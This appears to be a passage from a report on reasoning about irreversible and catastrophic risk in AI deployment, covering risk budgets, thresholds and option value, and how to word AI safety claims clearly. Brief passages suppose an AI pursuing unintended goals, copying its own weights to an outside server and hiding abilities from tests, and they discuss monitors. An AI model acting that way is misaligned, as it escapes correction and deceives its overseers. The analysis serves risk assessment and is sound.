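| 1% at first, halving every year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

If the risk of disaster in year n is 1%/n, disaster is certain in the long run, but the chance of survival stays above one half for more than 10²⁹ years. Eventual certainty is therefore a weak reason to reject a risk. The total risk over a period people care about is more informative.

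Some risks shrink over time. For software that may have no faults, each year without a failure makes a fault less likely. But if a language model has a fixed chance of producing a forbidden text, its yearly risk stays the same, or rises if the model is used more.

Someone who relies on averages can accept most of this. Halving a constant extinction risk from 1% to 0.5% a year raises a civilisation's average lifespan from about 100 years to about 200. The average is misleading if it covers only one year's harm and treats the end of the world as one bad year. Disagreement remains over gambles, such as one with a 60% chance of tripling the value of a civilisation's future and a 40% chance of leaving it with no future. Taking this gamble raises the expected value every time, but a civilisation that takes it ten times has only a 0.6% chance of surviving.

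### Paying to keep options open

Irreversibility can also justify caution for someone who cares only about averages. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of wild land that can't be restored once it is developed. They concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict irreversible activities to some extent. Their argument relies on quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

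A company that publishes a model's weights makes this kind of commitment because it can't recall the copies. Say there is a 90% chance that publication does 100 units of good and a 10% chance that it does 600 units of harm. Publishing now is worth 90 − 60 = 30 units on average. Waiting a year would reduce the good to 90 units. If tests during that year show which case is true, the company can publish only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 units. If the tests show nothing, waiting and then publishing is worth 81 − 60 = 21 units. The information is worth the difference, 60 units.

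The argument depends on the company learning something during the delay, which is difficult when failures are rare. A year of ordinary testing probably won't reveal a fault that appears once in a billion conversations. The company may learn more from a gradual release, provided it can still withdraw the model.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned this reasoning into a principle for regulators. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information arrives.

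A second principle calls for special precautions against catastrophic worst cases. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for it: people sometimes underestimate the expected value of huge losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and help much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Only the third is a reason to use something other than an average, since the first two are reasons to calculate averages properly and act on them.

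Sunstein is also a prominent critic of precaution. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) finds weak versions of the precautionary principle sensible, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration's statement that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. But a strong version, which forbids any act with a risk of harm, would also forbid many precautions, since they carry risks of their own.

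Delay can do irreversible harm too. If a company delays releasing a system that diagnoses cancer, some patients may die who would have lived. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, as when it requires spending on equipment that has only one use. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, adds that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time doesn't run backwards. Anyone writing a rule about irreversible harm therefore has to specify whether it protects future choices or irreplaceable things, such as a species.

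### Christiano on when averages are enough

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2018 that good average performance on the training data is not enough for powerful AI, because such systems could quickly cause irreversible damage. He wanted them never to fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs or with a small probability. He applied this requirement only to "malign" failures, in which a system remains competent but works towards a goal that nobody intended. If a system performs badly because it doesn't understand a new situation, the failure is "benign", and Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate such failures in the worst case.

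Developers can look for malign failures by training an adversary to find inputs that cause them. But if each new failure takes the adversary twice as long to find as the last, it will miss some that only real use can uncover. Christiano also considered formal verification and inspecting the network's internal workings, and hoped these approaches would work better together. Still, he called the difficulty of worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with current methods might be impossible.

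In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano says an average-case guarantee is enough in low-stakes situations, where no small number of decisions matters much. People then care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts behaving badly, retraining corrects it before the damage becomes serious and irreversible.

The formal version uses three quantities. ρ is the most that a single decision can change the expected value of the future, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. k is the delay, counted in decisions, before training catches up, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned system, to be at most a constant times

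ρk√T

Suppose ρ is €10, k is 1,000 and the constant is 1. After a million decisions, the bound is €10 million, or €10 per decision, which is no better than the worst case. After 10 billion decisions, it is €1 billion, or 10 cents per decision. But if one decision could destroy everything of value, ρ is the total value at stake, and the bound allows all of it to be lost.

Proofs of such bounds exist for simple training problems with convex losses. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but can't prove it. An average-case guarantee helps only if the average measures what people care about, and Christiano also warns that low stakes do not make a situation safe. Even if strong safeguards force every big change to happen slowly, the world could get worse in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

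An incorrect refund is a low-stakes mistake, because the company can repay the customer and retrain the model. But if an agent copies its own weights to an outside server, retraining the original does nothing to the copy. Anthropic's argument that its monitors would probably catch at least one of many harmful attempts therefore works only for mistakes that can be reversed.

### Demanding probability one

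A rule against any chance of catastrophe would forbid nearly everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. Switching off an AI system also carries some risk, because the people who take over its work make mistakes too.

The same difficulty affects moral theories that forbid some acts whatever the consequences. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers how such a theory could treat an act that might be of the forbidden kind. If the theory forbids any act that has some chance of breaking a promise, it forbids every act, since any act might break a forgotten promise. If it forbids only acts that are certain to break a promise, it forbids almost nothing. The remaining possibility is to set a threshold and forbid acts whose probability of breaking a promise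 is above, for example, 5%.

If catastrophe carries an infinite penalty, every risky option gets the same score, as with the drone in gusty wind, so a planner can't rank them. The planner could instead choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and use other considerations only to break ties. It would then give up any benefit, however large, to make a 1-in-a-trillion probability very slightly lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of rule implausibly fanatical.

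A demand for probability one is more realistic for specific actions that software can recognise and block, such as payments to an unapproved account.

### The two skiers

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) uses an example with two skiers to show that probability thresholds also have a problem. Each skier is about to trigger an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. The marksman's moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but never someone unaware of the danger.

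Suppose the threshold is 5% and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being unaware. The rule then allows the marksman to shoot either one alone, but forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one of them is unaware is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%.

The same thing can happen with a limit on the risk from each AI deployment, because many deployments that each stay within the limit can together make a catastrophe likely.

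The philosopher Christian Tarsney responds that a theory with absolute rules should judge each choice separately, since it doesn't allow one violation now to prevent several later. He acknowledges an odd result when one bullet would kill both skiers. The marksman may fire it only if he could also have shot them one at a time.

Another response, from Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, is to apply the threshold to each person at risk separately. Each skier has only a 4% chance of being wrongly killed, so the marksman may shoot both. Huemer objects with a case in which the threshold is 10%. A soldier can end a war by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. Each inhabitant has only a 10% chance of dying, so under the rule the soldier should destroy a city rather than shoot the man. Limiting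 each person's risk therefore doesn't limit how many people die together, so it is a poor safeguard against catastrophe.

### Lifetime risk budgets

A lifetime risk budget limits the sum of the probabilities of catastrophe over a series of acts. A budget of 1% for a century allows an average of 0.01% a year, and if the risk is higher in one year, less is left for the others. By the union bound, the chance of a catastrophe during the century is at most 1%. A budget that covers all future years also meets the condition for long-run survival, because it keeps the sum of the risks finite.

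Huemer argues that such a budget would make criminal justice impossible. Courts could convict only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the permitted risk, and would still exceed the total after enough trials. If all juries shared one budget, the standard of proof would have to rise with every conviction. If each jury had its own, two juries could reach different verdicts on the same evidence because of their jurors' earlier trials.

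Tarsney raises a similar objection. Suppose saving ten people justifies a 1% risk of killing an innocent person. If a thousand people each take that risk once, the chance that somebody innocent dies is about 99.996%. Tarsney finds it implausible that a thousand people may each take the risk once but one person may not take it a thousand times, merely because she has spent her "moral risk budget".

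These objections are weaker for a catastrophe that would affect everyone. Each wrongful conviction is a separate harm, and holding more trials also brings more justice. A civilisation, by contrast, can end only once, and its chance of ending depends on the total risk from all sources. But someone still has to divide the risk budget among AI developers. If each developer had its own budget of 1%, the total risk would grow with the number of developers. If they shared 1%, the first few could use it all and leave nothing for a later developer with a safer system.

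A budget also has to bind the people who make later decisions. After 50 years without a catastrophe, the risks already taken have done no harm, so a planner who considers only the future has no reason to count them. But if each year's planner uses up a new 1% budget, the chance of surviving a century is back to 37%.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

If there is no upper limit to how bad an outcome can be, an average can give enormous weight to very unlikely events. Suppose someone says that a routine software update has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of preventing 10³⁰ future lives. The expected loss is 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today, so someone minimizing expected loss would cancel the update. Philosophers call the willingness to base decisions on such tiny probabilities "fanaticism".

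The simplest remedy is to ignore any probability below a cut-off, but the ignored risks can add up. A developer who ignores every risk below 1 in a million per conversation could overlook hundreds of expected disasters in a billion conversations. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that a cut-off also makes decisions depend on how people describe the possibilities. For example, a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is above a cut-off of 1 in a million, but if an analyst lists it as 100 different jailbreaks, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, they all fall below it.

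Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* argues for ignoring some risks based on how abnormal the event would be, and so how much explanation it would need, rather than on its probability. A particular ticket winning a lottery needs no explanation, however unlikely it was to win. By this test, a developer probably couldn't ignore harmful answers that arise from ordinary random sampling, even if they were extremely rare.

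One can also limit how much any outcome counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a limit on the value of lives has strange results. Saving more people adds almost nothing close to the limit, so a slightly better chance of saving a large group would outweigh any number of extra lives. The capped cost scale has the same fault, because a much larger harm hardly changes the score.

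*Absolutism and its Limits* (Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn) finds it more promising to cap only the value of minor goods. If all the convenience an AI system could ever provide is worth at most 100 units and a catastrophe is a loss of 10 million, convenience can never justify a total risk above 1 in 100,000. This approach gives a reason for a particular lifetime risk budget, although people may disagree about the numbers behind it.

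The dispute may be less urgent for AI than it looks. The limits researchers have proposed run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, well above the probabilities in most philosophical examples. When a report gives a figure like 1 in 10²⁰, the chance that its argument is wrong is far greater than that.

### Four rules for one dam

In a hypothetical example, an AI agent will help run a dam for 50 years. Badly timed releases waste water, but this loss is recoverable because later rain replaces the water. If the dam bursts, it destroys the town below, a loss of 10,000 units. The operators can choose between three arrangements.

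- Free agent: the agent can open any gate. It wastes 1 unit of water in one year out of ten, and the dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting each year.
- Approval: an engineer must approve every opening of the main gates. The delays waste 2 units of water every year, but the yearly chance of a burst is 1 in 100,000.
- Locked gates: the agent can't open the main gates, and nobody else is on duty. It wastes as much water as the free agent, and the yearly chance of a burst is 1 in 5,000 because nobody can release floodwater.

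The table applies an average limit, a tail limit, a lifetime budget and an absolute bar on a named action. The tail limit caps the CVaR, here the average cost of the worst 1% of years.

| Rule | Free agent | Approval | Locked gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 1.5 units a year | 1.1, passes | 2.1, fails | 2.1, fails |
| Average cost of at most 50 units in the worst 1% of years | 101, fails | 12, passes | 201, fails |
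| At most a 0.1% chance of a burst in 50 years | 0.5%, fails | 0.05%, passes | 1%, fails |
| The agent never opens the main gates without approval | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Only the free agent meets the average limit, but it is ten times as likely to burst the dam as the approval arrangement. Approval and locked gates both fail the limit, although a burst is 20 times as likely with locked gates. The ranking depends on counting the loss of the town as 10,000 units. If it counted as more than about 21,000, approval would have a lower average loss than the free agent.

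The tail limit gives the burst more weight, but it depends on the same figure. If the software capped every harm value at 100 units, the worst 1% of years would average 2.0 units for the free agent and 2.1 for approval, so the free agent would look slightly safer.

The lifetime budget doesn't assign a cost to losing the town, so a badly chosen cost scale can't distort it. But it doesn't account for wasted water or, like any chance constraint, the number of people a burst would kill. It is also hard to check. By the rule of three, supporting a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 from operating records alone would take 300,000 years of dam operation without a burst. A regulator responsible for 1,000 dams that use the approval arrangement would face a 39% chance of at least one burst in 50 years if the risks were independent, and so may need a stricter budget than the owner of one dam.

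The rule against opening the gates is much easier to check, because engineers can inspect and test the software that controls them. But it permits keeping the gates locked, which is the most dangerous of the three arrangements.

Limiting the average is reasonable for wasted water, because the operators can see the losses and adjust the agent. For the burst, the lifetime budget is closest to what the town needs, since the dam must still be standing in 50 years. The bar can help the operators stay within that budget, but only if they also show that an engineer will be there to open the gates in a flood.

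## How should a safety claim be worded?

People living below a dam can use a figure like "a 0.05% chance of a burst in 50 years" only if they know what is being counted. Researchers have found that people interpret the same percentage in several ways.

### A 30% chance of what?

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, at least a little rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose this meaning, but only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan did. The most common answer in the European cities was that it would rain 30% of the time, and the second most common was that it would rain in 30% of the area. A few people thought that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

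Anyone who thinks a "30% chance of rain" refers to 30% of the time or area believes that it will certainly rain somewhere. Readers could similarly misread "99% safe" to mean that every answer from a chatbot is nearly harmless, when it means that one answer in 100 is harmful.

Years of seeing such forecasts helped only slightly. Dutch forecasters had used percentages since 1975, but their weather service's website explained a 30–70% chance as rain "in some places", which wrongly suggests that the percentage refers to area. The confusion made little difference to whether people took an umbrella. On average, people who understood the forecast took one at a 56% chance of rain, and those who thought it referred to area took one at 51%.

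The same confusion matters more in medicine. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. Many thought they would have problems in 30–50% of their sexual encounters, but he meant that three to five of every ten patients would have problems. A "1% chance of a harmful answer" is ambiguous in the same way, because the 1% could be a share of answers or of users.

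Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend always stating the reference class, the group of cases a percentage refers to. They also suggest telling people what the percentage doesn't mean, for example that a chance of rain doesn't describe how long it will rain. They didn't test this wording, but the psychiatrist's patients seemed less anxious once he talked about people instead of chances.

### How people read "very unlikely"

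Words leave even more room for interpretation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses seven standard phrases for probabilities. For example, "very likely" means more than 90%, and "very unlikely" means less than 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers what probabilities the panel meant in 13 sentences. A quarter put "very likely" below 70%. Among people who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the panel's upper limit. One of the three sentences with that phrase contained a double negative, which may explain part of the error.

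A later study collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports that people in every sample took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Adding the numerical range after each phrase helped. The journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of people understood the phrases correctly without numbers and 40% did with them.

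These results suggest that many readers will take "very low risk" to mean a higher risk than the developer has in mind. A developer who believes the risk is one in a million therefore has a reason to give the number. A standard list of phrases wouldn't solve the problem, because the risks in AI safety claims vary too widely. The panel's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%.

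### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Developers may fear that people will stop trusting a figure if it comes with a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people. Some read a plain figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others read the same figure with a numerical range or a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower.

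Across the first four experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and hardly changed trust in the people who produced it. The sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations. In the fifth experiment, readers of the BBC News website saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and some also saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain but didn't trust it significantly less.

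The experiments suggest that a developer who wants to admit uncertainty loses less trust by giving a range than by adding a vague caution. But the experiments concerned facts about the present, and people may react differently to uncertainty about a disaster.

### "Certified", "proven" and "trustworthy"

A few experiments have tested how people respond to such words in descriptions of AI. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing an inheritance of €100,000. Each person's adviser was either a human, an AI with no stated quality checks, an AI certified by an outside agency, or an AI described as mathematically proven to work correctly.

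Trust in the three AI advisers was almost identical, between 3.0 and 3.2 on a five-point scale. The median investment was €65,000 with the "proven" adviser and €50,000 with each of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. People with the "proven" adviser did feel they better understood how it worked.

That feeling may be misplaced. Tausch and colleagues describe one thing mathematicians could prove, which is that an adviser always gives cautious investors a low-risk portfolio. Such a proof would not stop an investor from losing money. But the participants read a much broader claim, that there were "formal guarantees for its correct functioning". The researchers also cite an earlier finding that shoppers expected better products from online shops with a seal, even though the seal covered only business and security practices.

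The word "trustworthy" can also suggest more than a developer can support. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The two groups were equally confident about using the technology, but the "trustworthy" group was more likely to agree that the AI cares about people's well-being. That group's guidelines mentioned caring about ethical norms, which may have caused the difference.

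Neither experiment tested whether people took a figure like 99% as an average or as a promise about each case. The participants in both were members of the public, and Tausch and colleagues say that professional buyers might respond differently. The evidence on how people misread weather and climate forecasts is therefore much better than the evidence on how buyers and officials read AI safety claims.

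### The parts of a complete claim

A complete claim answers the questions that readers otherwise answer for themselves.

| Part | Question | What readers may assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What counts as a failure, and who decides? | Any harm counts |
| Unit of exposure | Is the rate per answer, user, trip or year? | Whichever unit is most familiar to them |
| Distribution or adversary | Which inputs does the claim cover, and is anyone trying to cause a failure? | It covers their own use, and attacks too |
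| Kind of bound | Does it limit an average, a probability or every case? | It limits every case |
| Confidence level | How often does this method give a true bound? | The bound is certain |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the bound to hold? | Nothing in particular |
| What voids it | Which changes would end the claim? | It holds indefinitely |
| Expected failures | How many failures will there be at the planned scale? | None |

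A developer who knows how heavily people will use the system can calculate the last row from the others, but it is worth including because few readers will do the multiplication. On the first row, Budescu and colleagues warn that if an event is vague, such as a "large abrupt" change in an ocean current, people can disagree about what the event is as well as how probable it is. "Serious harm" is vague in the same way.

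### Three claims rewritten

The following claims and figures are invented. In the first, a company tells hospitals that its delivery robot "has learned a safe driving policy". A complete version could read:

> The robot has at most 2 collisions per 100 trips on average. This average does not limit the collisions on any one trip. We counted 170 collisions in 10,000 simulated daytime trips through three hospitals, which gives us 95% confidence in the limit. We assume that the simulator matches real corridors and that collisions on different trips are independent. The limit no longer applies if we update the software or use the robot at night or in another building. A hospital with 500 trips a day could average 10 collisions a day.

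A hospital manager now knows that "safe" referred to an average in a simulator and allows ten collisions a day. She can ask how hard the robot hits things, and she knows she needs new evidence before using it at night.

The second company says that its filter "blocks 99% of harmful requests".

> The filter missed 20 of 2,000 harmful requests, or 10 in 1,000. We drew the requests at random from those that our reviewers had judged harmful, all sent in March before we switched the filter on. We have 95% confidence that the average miss rate for requests like these is below 15 in 1,000, if the reviewers judged them correctly. The rate is higher for some users, and the filter missed 9 of the 60 requests that were not in English. Nobody in this test was trying to get past the filter, so the figure does not cover people who are. It also stops applying if we change the filter or the mix of requests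 changes. We estimate that we receive 20,000 harmful requests a day, so we expect the filter to miss about 200 a day.

The filter missed 15% of the harmful requests in other languages but only about 0.6% of those in English, a difference that wasn't visible in the 99% figure. Readers also learn that the company has no figure for deliberate attacks, though stopping them may be the main reason to buy a filter. The company's other safeguards have to catch the 200 harmful requests that the filter misses each day.

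The third claim is that a new model "poses a very low risk of catastrophe".

> Ten assessors estimated the probability that, in the next 12 months, the model will cause or enable an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Their estimates ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, with a median of 1 in 20,000. At the highest estimate, we would expect one such event in 1,000 years of use under the same conditions. The estimates are judgements, not measured rates, so they have no statistical confidence level. They cover all copies of the model, including those we use ourselves. They include misuse by small groups and harmful actions by the model itself, but not misuse by governments. The assessors assumed that nobody steals the model's weights, that our monitors stay on and that the model is not hiding abilities from our tests. We will withdraw the estimates after 12 months, or sooner if any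 of these assumptions proves false.

The rewrite shows how little the assessors agree, though it doesn't make the risk any better known. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 10 million a year could reject the model at once, because even the lowest estimate is ten times too high. Outsiders can also use the list of assumptions to recognize when the estimates no longer apply, for example if they learn that the company switched off its monitors for some customers.

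### Will anyone read it?

Each rewrite is more than ten times as long as the claim it replaces, and most people won't read that much. The developer can state the claim in one or two sentences for everyone, give the full version below them, and put the test data and proofs in a technical document.

The first layer has to work by itself. In Budescu and colleagues' climate experiment, some participants could open the panel's table of definitions with one click while reading each sentence. Only 19% of the ranges they gave fully matched the panel's definitions, compared with 13% for people without the table. On this strict measure, the match rate was 22% when the sentences included the panel's own wide ranges and 39% when they included narrower ones. So a link to the definitions isn't enough, and the number in the first sentence should be as specific as the evidence allows.

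For the filter, the first layer could read, "In our test, about 10 in every 1,000 harmful requests got through. We expect about 200 a day to get through, and more if people attack the filter." This wording uses natural frequencies, counts out of a stated group, like the psychiatrist's three to five patients out of ten. Readers can see that the group is harmful requests, not users or days. But a natural frequency can still hide differences within the group, such as the higher miss rate for other languages, so the full version has to report them.

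Short messages at the moment of use may also help. *Safety Nudges* (2026) studies a tool that warns people about risks while they use chatbots. In a follow-up, 27 of 45 participants said they were more careful with chatbot answers, or trusted them less, even without the tool, though what they said may not match what they do. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants got advice from an AI about whether people were over 21. Information about the AI's accuracy brought their beliefs about it closer to the truth, but made no meaningful difference to how they used the advice. Clear wording can't replace safeguards that work when people ignore it.

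### Numbers that look too exact

A figure like 1 in 20,000 can look like a measurement. Budescu notes that most people avoid giving exact probabilities for this reason. He advises pairing words with a range, and narrowing the range only when the authors are confident enough.

Readers sometimes notice how wide a range is. When Budescu and colleagues narrowed the ranges in the climate sentences, people's own estimates became more precise. A developer who gives too narrow a range will therefore make readers too sure. But van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of a range around an unemployment figure didn't significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. They suggest that without context, people may not know whether a range is wide. The claim about the new model could therefore add that the assessors' highest estimate is a thousand times their lowest.

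If nobody can defend even a wide range, the developer should say that there is no estimate and explain why, because that is more informative than "very low".

### Reporting the worst failures separately

A scraped wall counts the same as a patient's broken hip under the robot's limit of 2 collisions per 100 trips. If the robot knocked down a patient once in 10,000 trips, its average number of collisions would rise by less than 1%. At 500 trips a day, however, about 18 patients would be injured each year. A claim about the average should therefore come with a second claim that defines the failures that matter most and sets a separate limit for them.

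The second claim will usually look much weaker. If the robot knocked nobody down in its 10,000 simulated trips, the rule of three supports a limit of only 3 per 10,000 trips, or about 55 patients a year. Lowering the limit to one patient a year would take about 550,000 trips without such an accident. The company can reasonably object that "up to 55 patients" sounds alarming when nobody was knocked down in the tests. It should give both numbers and explain that the limit is high because the test was short. It can also run more tests or add other evidence, such as a cap on the robot's speed.

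### What candour costs

A company that publishes its expected failures may lose customers to one that only says "safe". *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) gives some evidence for this. Its 2,610 participants used a chatbot that was too eager to agree with them, and some saw a warning label. The two more candid labels slightly reduced people's desire to use the chatbot again, by 0.11 and 0.15 standard deviations. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about, though even a small effect could matter to a company with millions of users. The labels also did little to reduce the chatbot's influence on people.

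Reading about risks can also change people's opinions of safety work in general. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that people who read articles about severe dangers from AI became less confident that testing can make it safe. Describing AI in more or less human terms made little difference, so readers seem to respond more to a text's content than to its style.

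But vague praise may not help a company much either, since the "certified" and "proven" labels didn't raise trust in the financial advisers. News of an imaginary loss or gain affected trust far more. Tausch and colleagues also expected people to turn more sharply against a certified or proven adviser after a loss, but found no clear sign of this. So companies shouldn't be told that customers will punish them for promising too much.

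Lawyers may worry that a plaintiff will quote a sentence like "we expect to miss about 200 of them" as proof that the company knew about the harm. But a company that wrote only "blocks 99%" may have to explain why it left out the misses it expected. Which wording is legally riskier depends on the court and the law, and experiments on readers can't settle that. If regulators or large buyers required every company to use the same form, a candid company would at least not have to compete with companies that make vaguer claims.

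Some details can also help attackers. If a company announces that its filter is weaker in other languages, attackers learn what to try next. The company could give exact figures to regulators and outside reviewers, and tell the public only that the filter misses far more requests from some groups of users than the average suggests.
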